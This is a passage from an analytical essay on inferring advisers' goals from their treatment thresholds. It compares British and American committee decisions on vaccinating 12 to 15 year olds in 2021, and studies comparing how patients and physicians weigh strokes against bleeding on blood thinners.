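A doctor's treatment threshold is the risk of disease above which the doctor treats. At the threshold, the odds that the patient has the disease equal the harm of needless treatment divided by the benefit of needed treatment. A doctor who treats at any risk above 10 percent has threshold odds of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and so values the harm at one ninth of the benefit. Among 100 patients at exactly that risk, 10 have the disease and 90 do not. The doctor is indifferent between treating all of them and treating none, so helping 10 must matter as much to the doctor as harming 90.

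| Risk at which the adviser starts to recommend treatment | Harm of needless treatment as a share of the benefit of needed treatment |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1/99 |
| 5% | 1/19 |
| 10% | 1/9 |
| 20% | 1/4 |
| 50% | 1 |

The same rule works for tests. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold for a biopsy is therefore a 10 percent risk, which means he regards missing such a cancer as nine times worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk were at least 20 percent, so he regards a missed cancer as only four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. If he saw this doctor with a risk of 15 percent, the doctor would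 advise a biopsy that he has reason to refuse, even if they agreed about the risk.

A single recommendation only sets a limit on how a doctor weighs harm against benefit. If a doctor advises treatment at a risk of 30 percent, the lowest risk at which they would treat is 30 percent or less, so they weigh the harm at no more than three sevenths of the benefit. If the same doctor advises another patient against treatment at a risk of 5 percent, they weigh the harm at no less than one nineteenth of the benefit. That range is still wide, and it is quicker to ask the doctor at what risk the advice would change.

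Ana's case needs a small adjustment, because she would suffer the side effects whether or not the treatment helped her. If chemotherapy lowers her risk of recurrence by ten percentage points, it prevents ten recurrences among 100 women like her, and all 100 go through the treatment. An oncologist who advises it must therefore think a recurrence is at least ten times as bad as the treatment. (The formula gives nine because *B* is what remains after subtracting the side effects.) Ana can probably say whether "ten times as bad" sounds right, even if she can't say exactly what her career is worth to her.

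### What each committee had to decide

Public committees leave more of a record than doctors do. In 2021, Britain and the United States had to decide whether to offer the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine to children aged 12 to 15. In May, the US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), recommended it. In early September, Britain's Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) did not advise a programme for healthy children. Ten days later, the chief medical officers of the four UK nations recommended one dose for all 12- to 15-year-olds, and ministers agreed. A parent following the news could easily have concluded that the experts disagreed about whether the vaccine was good for children.

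In its statement of 3 September, JCVI (2021) said that it had the expertise to weigh health benefits against health risks, but that examining the effects on education in detail was outside its remit. It suggested that ministers ask the chief medical officers about those effects. The committee was also answering a policy question, whether to offer the vaccine to every healthy child in the age group, while a parent had to decide whether to accept it for one child. On that narrower question, JCVI thought the benefits were "marginally greater" than the known harms, so its advice did not mean that vaccination would leave a child worse off.

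In *Expertise, Values, Scientific Advice*, White (2025) traced the decision through the committee's minutes. The members voted by a majority against recommending a programme on the basis of the health benefits alone, but they noted that they were not ruling one out.

The chief medical officers published their own remit, *Terms of reference for UK CMO advice on universal vaccination of children* (2021). It required them to use JCVI's figures without reassessing them, and to count only benefits and harms to 12 to 15 year olds, whether direct or indirect. They seem to have kept to this. Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, attended many of the meetings. He told MPs that when doctors brought up benefits to other groups, those present deliberately set those points aside (House of Commons Education Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2021).

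ACIP had a wider remit from the start. Its form for vaccine decisions, published as CDC's *ACIP Evidence to Recommendations for Use of Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine*, has headings for the size of the public health problem, benefits and harms, people's values, acceptability, use of resources, equity and feasibility.

Outsiders who haven't seen a committee's remit have to guess its goals. That summer, JCVI had described preventing hospitalisations and deaths as the primary aim of the vaccination programme. Peter English, a retired consultant in communicable disease control, told the Science Media Centre that the committee had clearly been told to consider nothing else. His guess was reasonable but too narrow for at least the September decision. White found that members then agreed to take long COVID into account "qualitatively", because they had no figures for it, and also discussed peace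 of mind and quality of life.

### Which outcomes counted, and for whom

| Body | Whose benefits counted | Outcomes counted | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACIP, May 2021 | Adolescents and the wider community | Illness and side effects, community transmission, resources, equity | Two doses for everyone aged 12 to 15 |
| JCVI, September 2021 | Healthy 12 to 15 year olds | Direct health benefits and harms | No universal programme for now |
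| Chief medical officers, September 2021 | 12 to 15 year olds | JCVI's outcomes, plus schooling, mental health and the effect on other vaccination programmes | One dose for all |

ACIP's published reasons covered a wider range of benefits than those of JCVI or the chief medical officers. In *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices' Interim Recommendation for Use of Pfizer-BioNTech*, Wallace, Woodworth and colleagues (2021) wrote that vaccination would be important both to protect adolescents and to reduce transmission in the community. JCVI left indirect benefits out of its advice, and the chief medical officers counted them only when they helped children of the same age.

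In the British sequence, the UK Chief Medical Officers presented education as a health matter. In their letter to ministers, *Universal vaccination of children and young people aged 12 to 15 years* (2021), they called it one of the most important drivers of public health and mental health, and argued that long disruption could damage health for life. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, told MPs that the advice was "completely medical". On this account, the officers had the same goal as JCVI, children's health, but took a longer view of what affects it.

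A recommendation may also be meant to benefit a group, not only the person deciding whether to follow it. Caroline Johnson, an MP and practising paediatrician, asked Whitty about vaccinating a healthy white boy in a rural area who had already had COVID-19 and whose school had seen little disruption. Boys have a higher risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that the vaccine occasionally causes, and this boy already had some immunity. Whitty answered that the benefit to him would be smaller but not zero, and that a programme excluding such children would be hard to run. He also said it was legitimate to count benefits to other children in the same class. That is a sensible goal for a national programme, but the boy's parents may have been thinking only about him.

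### What the figures imply

JCVI published estimates for healthy 12 to 15 year olds, and the next month's arguments were largely about how to weigh them. They can be compared with American estimates from June 2021, when ACIP met again after reports of myocarditis in young men. *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients* (Gargano, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gave separate estimates for boys and girls.

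| Per million doses | Hospital admissions prevented | Intensive care admissions prevented | Myocarditis cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCVI, first dose | 87 | 2.4 | 3 to 17 |
| JCVI, second dose | 5.7 | 0.2 | 12 to 34 |
| Gargano and colleagues, boys aged 12 to 17 | 215 | 71 | 56 to 69 |
| Gargano and colleagues, girls aged 12 to 17 | 183 | 38 | 8 to 10 |

(The American rows credit each second dose with the whole benefit of being fully vaccinated, and count only myocarditis after that dose. JCVI also expected each dose to prevent 13 to 15 cases per million of PIMS-TS, a rare inflammatory condition that can follow infection.)

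In JCVI's case, the first dose prevents between 5 and 29 hospital admissions for each case of myocarditis it causes. JCVI said that the benefits were greater than the harms, so its decision not to advise a programme must have depended on something other than how it weighed these two outcomes. If it had declined because the harms were greater, it would have had to regard one case of myocarditis as worse than at least five admissions.

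JCVI wanted the benefits to exceed the harms by a comfortable margin. Suppose one case of myocarditis is as bad as four hospital admissions. At the upper estimate of 17 cases, the harm is equivalent to 68 admissions, and the benefit is 87 admissions prevented, or about 1.3 times the harm. A committee that recommends any vaccine with a net benefit would recommend this one, but a committee that wants the benefit to be twice the harm would not, even though both agree about the facts and about how bad myocarditis is.

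JCVI gave two reasons for its caution. It wrote that, for childhood vaccines, the British public values safety more highly relative to benefits, which is a claim about values. It also wrote that nobody yet knew how children with myocarditis would fare over months or years. Minutes that the UK's Covid-19 inquiry later made available also record that lasting effects could not be ruled out (JCVI, 2025). We can't tell from the published figures how much each reason contributed. Better data on long-term harm could have changed the advice if JCVI was cautious mainly because that harm was unknown, but might not have if it was cautious mainly because of the extra weight it gave to safety.

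According to White, the standard in the minutes was that benefits must "markedly" outweigh risks, which is much clearer than anything in the public statement. But that autumn, The BMJ reported that neither the minutes nor the data behind the decision were public. The latest available minutes were from February, although the committee's policy was to publish drafts within six weeks.

The chief medical officers' trade-off is harder to work out. They accepted that the health benefit alone was too small to justify vaccination and said that the benefit to schooling made up the difference, but they did not say how much schooling was enough. Whitty told MPs that modelled estimates of the school days saved ranged from 110,000 to 12 million, depending mainly on whether infections surged over the winter. Johnson pointed out that this was between about 15 minutes and four days for each of 3 million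 children. Getting the vaccine took longer than the lower figure, since each child had to wait 15 minutes after the injection. She repeatedly asked how much disruption would justify vaccination but never got a number.

Whitty had a reasonable answer to part of this. The disruption fell most heavily on poorer areas, where parents were less able to help with lessons at home, so an average would miss most of the damage. He also described vaccination as an insurance policy against a bad winter. Both points explain why he gave schooling more weight than Johnson's averages suggest. But neither point establishes his threshold, and a parent could not have learned from his evidence whether a quiet winter would have made the programme pointless.

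### What would have reversed the advice

JCVI answered the last question on the list better than most advisers do. It said that new facts from longer follow-up of myocarditis might lead it to reconsider, and it told ministers whom to ask if their aims included schooling. White reports another clue from the minutes, that members were willing to consider indirect benefits if the direct benefits and harms to children were fairly evenly balanced.

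Without schooling on the list, the chief medical officers would have given the opposite advice, because they had accepted JCVI's view that the individual benefit could not justify a universal offer. Different facts could also have reversed their advice. JCVI thought any impact on transmission might be relatively small, while the officers judged that vaccination would probably make outbreaks in schools less likely. If the vaccine had done little to stop children infecting each other, or if schools had stopped sending pupils home, the benefit to schooling would have been smaller. The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health was already calling for a review of routine testing of pupils without symptoms.

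White discusses a related objection that Giubilini made in 2021. Much of the lost schooling came from the government's rules on closures and isolation, so vaccination was partly protecting children from harm caused by those rules. If the rules were meant to protect older people, the programme was indirectly serving older people too, even though the terms of reference excluded them. Anyone asking what would reverse the advice should therefore consider different policies as well as different facts, though the objection doesn't show that the officers were insincere.

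ACIP faced a real test of this kind. When it voted 14 to 0 in May, with one member recused, its evidence came mainly from one trial of about 2,200 adolescents, half of whom received the vaccine. A trial of that size has almost no chance of revealing myocarditis, because even at the highest rate in the table, you would expect fewer than 0.1 cases among 1,100 vaccinated adolescents. Wallace and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on serious side effects as very low. Six weeks later the committee had 1,226 reports of myocarditis across all ages, and it kept its recommendation.

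That second decision also makes community transmission look less decisive than it does in the May report. Gargano and colleagues presented the benefits to the vaccinated person separately from the benefits to the population, and found that the individual benefits alone exceeded the risks in every group. ACIP also discussed transmission, new variants, equity and the return to school and social life, but it might well have made the same recommendation without considering any of them.

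### Did the committees disagree about the facts?

Philosophers interpret this episode differently. Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2023), in *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy*, treat it mainly as a disagreement among experts. On their account, JCVI and the CDC presumably defined young adolescents' best medical interests in the same way, but disagreed over whether the evidence showed that vaccination served those interests. Parents then had two groups of well-qualified experts whose views might cancel each other out. White thinks the committees applied different standards for which benefits count, whose benefits count, and how far the benefits must exceed the risks. Laypeople can help to answer many of these questions.

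The committees' own statements support White on the main point. JCVI and ACIP both thought that the benefits to the children exceeded the known risks, so they agreed on the question that Giubilini and colleagues describe, and their views did not cancel out. They differed over how large a benefit must be before a committee recommends a vaccine to everyone. The hospital figures fit this too, because ACIP recommended vaccination for boys at three or four admissions prevented per case of myocarditis, while JCVI did not recommend it at five or more for a first dose.

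ACIP made its first recommendation in May, almost four months before JCVI's decision and before myocarditis was a known concern, so we can learn little from it about how ACIP weighed that risk. White acknowledges this, and also that ACIP publishes no minutes to compare with JCVI's. The June decision is a better comparison because ACIP had reports of myocarditis by then and had estimated the rates. It still said the benefits clearly outweighed the risks, despite having little information about long-term effects.

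But the two committees used different estimates. The American estimates of intensive care admissions prevented were 15 to 28 times JCVI's estimate for two doses. For boys, ACIP expected to prevent about one intensive care admission per case of myocarditis, while JCVI's first-dose figures imply fewer than one. Someone who cares mostly about intensive care would therefore find ACIP's case for vaccinating boys stronger than JCVI's, although the hospital figures suggest the opposite.

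This gap need not reflect a scientific dispute, because each committee could have accepted the other's figures as right for the other's country. JCVI's figures covered only healthy children, whereas more than half of the American adolescents in hospital with COVID-19 had an underlying condition. The Americans included 16- and 17-year-olds, assumed that the vaccine was 95 percent effective, and projected May's infection rates over 120 days. Whitty roughly estimated that half of the children in Britain had already had the virus. JCVI's minutes include a standing notice that its advice may not apply in other epidemiological circumstances.

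In *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, Watson (2025) thinks that JCVI and the CDC disagreed about the facts, so laypeople should have suspended judgement about the vaccine's safety in children. This has the same problem as Giubilini and colleagues' account. He also thinks that JCVI and the British government had different aims. That fits the documents better, although "disagreement" is too strong a word when JCVI itself proposed that someone else consider schooling. Whitty and Van-Tam both told MPs that they accepted JCVI's conclusions. The two British bodies differed on only one factual matter, transmission, about which JCVI was more doubtful.

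Giubilini and colleagues also say that experts can disagree partly because they make different value judgements, and they fault experts for not being open about those judgements. In practice, then, they differ less from White than it first appears, since both would have had the committees tell parents what they were weighing. But a parent who accepted White's reading could have asked whether she, too, wanted a wide margin of safety, and whether missed schooling mattered for her child. That would have been more useful than waiting for the experts to agree.

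### What a participant's account can add

Official documents list what a committee considered, but they rarely show which considerations people felt strongly about. Participants sometimes explain this themselves. Francis Collins directed the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, until the end of 2021. In 2023 he spoke about the pandemic at an event held by Braver Angels, a group that brings together Americans with opposing politics. He said that people in public health have a narrow view of the right decision. They "attach infinite value to stopping the disease and saving a life" and zero value to whether this disrupts people's lives, ruins the economy or keeps children out of school. He called this a mistake and said he had made it too.

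Few officials describe their own implied trade-off so bluntly. In the threshold formula, an infinite benefit makes *H*/*B* zero, so one should intervene however small the risk. A recipient who had reason to think a recommendation came from someone with that outlook would have good grounds to weigh the harms and benefits herself.

But this is one man's recollection, given three years after the first lockdowns to an audience that had come to hear opponents find common ground. Collins was a geneticist running a research agency, and he could not have known what thousands of epidemiologists and local health officials privately valued. He was probably also exaggerating, since nobody who placed infinite value on stopping the disease would have left supermarkets open. His remarks are reasonable evidence of his own thinking and perhaps that of close colleagues, but they cannot show that the whole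 profession shared it, or that any particular recommendation would have been different without it.

The child vaccination decisions don't fit Collins's description well. JCVI declined to recommend a programme that it expected to prevent hospital admissions, and schooling was the deciding factor for the chief medical officers. These were British decisions, made more than a year into the pandemic, so they don't refute what he said about American officials in 2020. But they show that public health advisers can have quite different goals, and that one has to look at the particular recommendation.

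### Where the procedure runs out

Several goals can fit the same recommendation. JCVI may have kept a wide margin of safety to respect the public's view that childhood vaccines should be especially safe, or to protect uptake, because parents who lose confidence in one vaccine may refuse others. White finds that JCVI has generally studied public attitudes for the second reason, to make sure that enough people will accept a programme. Both goals lead to the same advice here, but they would lead to different advice about a vaccine that the public wrongly believed to be dangerous. A recipient can learn more about an adviser's goals by comparing several decisions. JCVI, for example, doesn't always consider only the benefits to the children being vaccinated. It has recommended flu vaccine for children mainly to protect older and high-risk people, and COVID-19 vaccine for those aged 12 and over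 who live with someone whose immune system is suppressed.

Factual beliefs and goals are also hard to separate. Suppose two doctors agree about how bad the disease and the side effects are. One thinks the treatment does nine times as much good for a patient who needs it as harm for one who doesn't, so she treats when the chance that a patient needs it is at least 10 percent. The other thinks it works only half as well, so his threshold is about 18 percent. A patient who compared their thresholds might conclude that the second doctor cares more about side effects, when the two disagree only about how well the treatment works. She would need to ask each doctor about that before judging their values. Inductive risk can also make a committee's beliefs and goals hard to separate, for instance when members decide how much evidence to demand about a rare side effect.

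Finally, a committee may have no single goal to find. When ACIP's working group considered whether the vaccine would increase health equity, the most common answer was "probably", almost as many members said that it would, and the rest were split across five other options. The published form records the answer as "probably increased". JCVI decided by majority vote, and people can vote the same way for different reasons. If one member opposes a programme because of myocarditis, another opposes it because it would delay flu vaccinations, and a third supports it, the committee votes two to one against, even though each objection is rejected by two of the three members. A statement that gave both reasons would describe a goal that none of them holds. In such a case, it is better to ask how the members voted and why than to keep looking for a shared goal.

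## Finding out what recipients want

Once a recipient has worked out the adviser's goal, she needs to compare it with her own. Most people have never put a figure on how much discomfort they would accept to avoid a given danger, and an adviser who doesn't ask has to guess. Researchers have two main ways to measure this. In the *threshold technique*, an interviewer varies one benefit or harm until the person's choice changes. In a *discrete-choice experiment*, people choose repeatedly between described options, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters.

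Researchers have asked both patients and doctors such questions, often about atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. It allows clots to form in the heart, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Blood thinners such as warfarin prevent many of these strokes but can also cause bleeding, typically in the stomach or gut.

### Varying a risk until the choice switches

Alonso-Coello, Montori and colleagues (2008), in *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation*, set out the threshold technique step by step. The interviewer first uses illustrated charts to explain what strokes, severe bleeds and daily treatment are like. To check that the person has understood, the interviewer offers a choice between two fictitious drugs that differ only in how many strokes they prevent, and excludes anyone who picks the worse one. The main questions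 look like this:

> Of 100 people who take aspirin, 8 will have a stroke over the next two years and 2 will have a severe bleed. Of 100 people who take warfarin, 5 will have a stroke and 19 will have a severe bleed. Which would you take?

The interviewer changes only the number of bleeds on warfarin from one question to the next, starting at random with either no extra bleeds or 17 and then alternating between high and low numbers. Suppose a woman accepts warfarin with no extra bleeds, refuses it with 17, accepts it with 1, refuses it with 16, and so on, until she accepts 9 and refuses 10. Her threshold is 9 extra bleeds for three strokes prevented, so she regards a stroke as about three times as bad as a bleed. Interviewers alternate the numbers, which is known as ping-ponging, because people who start at one end and move one step at a time may give answers that depend on where they started.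 If someone accepts 17 extra bleeds, the interviewer moves on to a second chart that goes up to 38, and after that asks for the maximum they would accept.

The result is an implied trade-off in the same form as the one implied by a doctor's treatment threshold, so the two are easy to compare.

### Choosing between described drugs

A patient may care about more than two outcomes, and varying each of them in turn would take a long time. In a discrete-choice experiment, several outcomes change at once. Okumura, Inoue and colleagues (2015), in *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary blood thinners. Their questions described four outcomes at a time, but a simplified one using risks from their survey would be:

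> With drug A, your chance of a disabling stroke in the next year is 1 percent and your chance of a major bleed is 3 percent. With drug B, your chance of a disabling stroke is 3 percent and your chance of a major bleed is zero. Which would you choose?

Drug A lowers the risk of a stroke by two percentage points and raises the risk of a bleed by three, so someone who thinks a stroke is more than one and a half times as bad as a bleed should choose A. One answer shows only whether a person puts the ratio above or below one and a half, so the researchers wrote 54 pairs with different combinations of risks. Each patient answered nine, and each doctor answered 24, six for each of four described patients.

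The researchers then look for the weights that best explain the choices. In the standard model, an option's badness is the sum of its risks, each multiplied by its weight. If *D* is the amount by which B is worse than A, the chance that someone chooses A is

1/(1 + e<sup>−*D*</sup>).

When the options are equally bad, *D* is zero and the chance of choosing A is one half. That chance approaches 1 as B gets worse. The model allows for some inconsistency in that a person who slightly prefers A will still sometimes choose B. Okumura and colleagues used a version in which the weights also vary from person to person.

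The threshold technique measures the rate at which each person would trade one outcome for another, which is what a doctor advising that person needs to know. A discrete-choice experiment covers more outcomes, but nine answers are too few to learn much about one individual, so its results mostly describe groups.

### What patients and doctors would accept

In the best-known comparison, *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation* (2001), Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues interviewed 63 physicians in Nova Scotia who treated atrial fibrillation and 61 patients at high risk of developing it. They avoided patients who already had the condition, because people who have already chosen a treatment may adjust their answers to justify the choice. The interviewers told everyone that warfarin would cut strokes from 12 to 4 per 100 people over two years. For that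 benefit, patients would accept an average of 17.4 extra severe bleeds per 100 people and physicians 10.3, or 2.2 and 1.3 bleeds per stroke prevented. The patients' true average must be higher, because 35 of the 61 still accepted the drug at 22 extra bleeds, where the charts used in the interviews stopped.

It's less clear how often this difference would change the advice. The trials that Devereaux and colleagues used suggest that warfarin causes about two extra severe bleeds per 100 people over two years, far below either group's average threshold. The difference in values would therefore matter mainly for patients who had an unusually high risk of bleeding or whose doctors had unusually low thresholds (physicians' thresholds ranged from 1 to 22). Devereaux and colleagues suggest that this variation among physicians may partly explain why so many eligible patients were not getting blood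 thinners. But Alonso-Coello and colleagues report that doctors' most common reason for withholding warfarin was a high risk of bleeding, and that doctors seem to judge this risk no better than chance. Some of the undertreatment may therefore have come from factual mistakes.

In the Japanese survey, 152 patients weighted a disabling stroke 2.6 times as heavily as major bleeding outside the skull, while 164 physicians weighted the two equally. The average patient would choose drug A in the example above, and the average physician would choose drug B. The full results give each outcome's weight relative to death, which counts as 1.

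| Outcome | Patients | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling stroke | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Non-disabling stroke | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Major bleeding outside the skull | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Heart attack | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Moderate bleeding | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Patients thought 100 disabling strokes were about as bad as 62 deaths, and physicians thought they were about as bad as 16. Relative to death, physicians considered major bleeding slightly less serious than patients did. They were more cautious about blood thinners because they gave so little weight to disability, or so much to death. A patient who heard only that doctors worry more about bleeding might try to reassure her doctor about that, when she should be telling him what she thinks living with a disability would be like.

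The comparison has some weaknesses. Patients were choosing for themselves, while physicians were choosing for four imaginary patients aged 71 to 80, two of whom had already had a stroke. Two thirds of the patients were already on a blood thinner, so many had a past decision to justify. Bayer, which sells one, funded the study. The result also didn't hold in the United States, where the same team, Okumura, Inoue and colleagues, gave the survey to 186 patients and 107 physicians. *Comparing Patient and Physician Risk Tolerance for Bleeding Events Associated with Anticoagulants* reports no statistically significant difference overall. On one trade-off, moderate bleeding against non-disabling strokes, patients were less willing than physicians to accept bleeding.

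The Spanish study that followed the 2008 plan also found no difference between the typical patient and the typical physician. Alonso-Coello, Montori and colleagues (2015), in *Values and preferences for oral antithrombotic therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation*, interviewed 96 patients and 96 physicians. The median number of extra bleeds they would accept to prevent three strokes was 10 in both groups. Patients' answers ranged from 0 to 100, and physicians' from 0 to 50. Both groups had a cluster of answers below 10, but only patients had a second cluster above 35.

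The team had expected that better descriptions might narrow the gap. They suspected that the Canadian physicians had silently allowed for the inconvenience of warfarin and for deaths from bleeding, which the interviewers had not stressed to patients. If so, patients who heard about these things should have accepted fewer bleeds, but they don't seem to have. More than half of the Canadian patients accepted at least 22 bleeds for eight strokes, so their median was at least 2.75 bleeds per stroke, compared with 3.3 in Spain. The gap closed because the Spanish physicians accepted far more bleeding than the Canadian ones. It's hard to say why they did, because the studies also differed in country, decade and comparison drug.

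### How equal medians can hide bad advice

When doctors and patients have equal medians, a doctor at the median who advises by their own values will give advice that suits the median patient, but not necessarily other patients. Suppose a drug prevents three strokes per 100 people over two years and causes 12 extra bleeds. The median doctor would accept only 10 extra bleeds for that benefit and so would advise against the drug, and the median patient would refuse it too.

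In a made-up example with the medians and ranges that Alonso-Coello and colleagues found, ten patients have thresholds of 0, 2, 4, 6, 10, 10, 20, 36, 40 and 100 bleeds, and ten doctors have thresholds of 0, 4, 6, 8, 10, 10, 14, 20, 30 and 50. Four of the patients would accept 12 bleeds, but a doctor with the median threshold of 10 would not, and so gives all four the wrong advice.

Choosing doctors at random doesn't help. Four of the ten doctors would recommend the drug, and the same share of patients would accept it. A random doctor and patient would both accept the drug with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and both refuse it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the advice fits the patient 52 percent of the time. In Duijf's terms, goal alignment for this decision is barely better than a coin toss, even though the two groups have the same median and the same share in favour of the drug.

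| Extra bleeds for three strokes prevented | Patients who would accept | Doctors who would recommend | Chance that the advice fits the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 82% |
| 5 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 62% |
| 12 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 52% |
| 35 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 66% |

Compared with aspirin, warfarin causes 1.4 extra major bleeds outside the skull for every 2.8 strokes it prevents, which is close to the first row. The doctor's own values would therefore seldom matter for an average patient, but they would matter a great deal for someone who bleeds easily. Knowing the patients' median doesn't help that person's doctor, who would still be wrong about four patients in ten. Asking each patient whether she would accept 12 bleeds to prevent three strokes would let the doctor get all ten right, provided their answers are reliable.

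### Newer studies

Researchers have recently paid more attention to differences among patients. Suri, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Preferences for Antithrombotic Therapy for Stroke Prevention*, interviewed 275 people with an average age of 81 at a pacemaker and defibrillator clinic. On average, they would accept eight major bleeds to prevent one stroke. About 49 percent mainly wanted to avoid strokes, 17 percent mainly wanted to avoid bleeds, and 15 percent could accept either. The remaining 19 percent, whom the researchers call idealists, would accept neither. No drug can satisfy the idealists, so a doctor would first have to explain to them that every option carries one risk or the other.

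In another recent study, *Post-operative anticoagulation therapy after knee or hip replacement*, researchers showed surgical patients videos of the possible outcomes and found that the patients fell into three groups. For each group, one feature of treatment outweighed everything else. A doctor may only need to find out which group such a patient is in.

*Physician and Patient Preferences for Oral Anticoagulation Therapy Decision Making* (Kılıckesmez, Aras and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey in Türkiye in which 230 patients and 194 cardiologists picked the most and least important items from lists of treatment features. Both groups ranked preventing strokes first, with about three times the weight of avoiding major bleeding, which came second. But these two features made up 97 percent of the total weight for cardiologists and only 77 percent for patients, who also cared about regular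 blood tests and whether an antidote was available. So a cardiologist could weigh strokes against bleeds exactly as a patient would and still leave out something the patient wanted to discuss. The lists didn't give numbers of strokes or bleeds, so the weights don't show what trade-off anyone would accept. Pfizer, which sells a blood thinner, employed five of the ten authors and paid the others.

Researchers can also build patients' preferences directly into the analysis of a trial. *Patient-Centered Evaluation of Anticoagulation in Atrial Fibrillation* (Shoji, Gouda and colleagues, 2026) used data on 58,634 people from four trials that compared newer blood thinners with warfarin. It weighted seven outcomes, including death, strokes and bleeds, using an earlier survey of 1,028 patients. Over two years, people on the newer drugs had the equivalent of 11.74 deaths per 100, compared with 12.85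 on warfarin. Among 5,913 frail participants, those on the newer drugs did worse by the equivalent of 0.5 deaths per 100, but the margin of error ran from 1.4 better to 2.4 worse. A guideline committee that used such figures would be pursuing its patients' average goal instead of its own. A patient who dreads bleeding may still need different advice from the average patient, which is the problem in the worked example.

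### What distorts the answers

All these methods assume that people have a trade-off in mind and can report it, which is often doubtful. One check is to ask for the same trade-off in two ways. Devereaux and colleagues also fixed warfarin's harm at two extra bleeds and asked patients how many strokes it would have to prevent to be worth taking. The average answer was 1.8, which means accepting about 1.1 bleeds per stroke prevented, half the rate patients gave when the interviewer varied the bleeds. The two answers may still be consistent, because taking warfarin also means daily pills and regular blood tests. If that burden, for 100 people, is as bad as two and a half bleeds, both answers imply that a stroke is about two and a half times as bad as a bleed.

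ARTESiA, the trial behind the clinic interviews, allows a similar check of the patients' answers, and the mismatch is much harder to explain. In the trial, the blood thinner apixaban caused about 2.7 more major bleeds than aspirin per 100 high-risk patients over four years. People who would accept eight bleeds to prevent one stroke should gladly take apixaban if it prevented even one stroke. But when Suri and colleagues asked how many strokes it would have to prevent, the average answer was five. The idealists may have pulled that average up, but a doctor who asked only one of the two questions could still have badly misjudged what many of these patients wanted.

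Descriptions also matter, because people tend to give more weight to a burden when someone spells out its parts. "Regular monitoring" may count for less than a list of clinic visits, needles and forbidden foods. In *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) first tested their survey in interviews with 15 patients. The interviews supported the decision to describe outcomes by how much lasting disability they cause, instead of listing types of bleeding. That is probably easier to understand, but it hides whether a disability came from a stroke or from the drug, which some patients may care about.

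Many people also lack the experience or information to answer well. The Canadian team excluded anyone who had already had a stroke or a severe bleed. In a commentary published with the study, the general practice researcher Tom Fahey pointed out that patients who have bled on warfarin report a noticeably lower quality of life, so those who haven't may worry too little about bleeding. People also don't always absorb the information they are given. Devereaux and colleagues describe an earlier study in which patients who turned down warfarin said they were not at risk of a stroke, just after seeing charts that showed they were. A doctor who assumed their refusal reflected their values would have missed this factual error.

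Some people may form their preferences only during the interview. Wang and colleagues repeated one of their questions later in the survey, and 71 percent of the 307 participants gave the same answer. Random answers would have matched about a third of the time, because there were three options. In another question, two drugs were identical except that one had better outcomes, yet 13 percent of participants failed to choose it. Most participants finished the choice questions in under five minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. The averages can still be informative, because random errors partly cancel out across hundreds of people, but one patient's answers to such a survey are too unreliable to base her treatment on.

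Face-to-face interviews probably do better. Devereaux and colleagues cite several studies in which people's thresholds stayed stable over time. But a stable answer can still depend on the method. In one study they describe, researchers worked out each patient's treatment threshold using both a trade-off interview and a formula that combined the patient's ratings of each outcome with its probability. The two methods often led to different recommendations. When patients saw both results, more than twice as many said they would go by the interview as by the formula. This suggests that people can judge which figure represents them better, even if they could not have produced either unaided.

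### Asking a whole public

A body that advises a country can't interview everyone, and may have to rely on opinion surveys alone. In the largest recent survey of attitudes to scientists, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. They asked how much priority scientists should give to four goals, and how much people thought scientists actually gave them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average priority people wanted was 4.49 for improving public health, 4.38 for solving energy problems and 4.09 for reducing poverty. Developing defence and military technology came last, and people thought scientists gave it more priority than they should.

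Marques, Mede and Cologna (2025), who co-authored the survey, report in *Survey says most people trust scientists* that the gap between the priorities people want scientists to have and those they perceive is associated with how much they trust scientists. People also saw scientists as highly competent but less open to feedback. These results fit the idea that trust depends partly on shared goals, but they don't show which comes first. Someone who already distrusts scientists may assume that they work mainly for the military. The gap also depends on what people believe scientists do. If that belief is wrong, better information might close the gap, but if it is right, scientists would have to change what they work on.

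A more basic limitation for an advisory body is that the ratings didn't require anyone to give anything up, so a person could rate every goal 5. Someone who wants more research on public health may still oppose closing schools to slow an epidemic. A discrete-choice experiment would be more useful. When MPs asked England's chief medical officer how much disruption to schooling would justify vaccinating children, they never got a number. Researchers could have asked parents to choose between programmes with different numbers of missed school days, hospital admissions and cases of myocarditis, and estimated that number from their choices. The answers would have varied, and deciding whose should count is a political problem, but the chief medical officers could have compared their own trade-off with those of the people they were advising.

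### Working out values together

Surveys also let researchers choose the questions, so people can weigh only the outcomes the researchers list, in the researchers' words. DiMarco (2023), in *Cooperative Epistemic Trustworthiness*, argues that philosophers have written a lot about reconciling scientists' values with the public's but have neglected how scientists should learn the public's values. DiMarco proposes that experts and non-experts refine value judgements together over several rounds.

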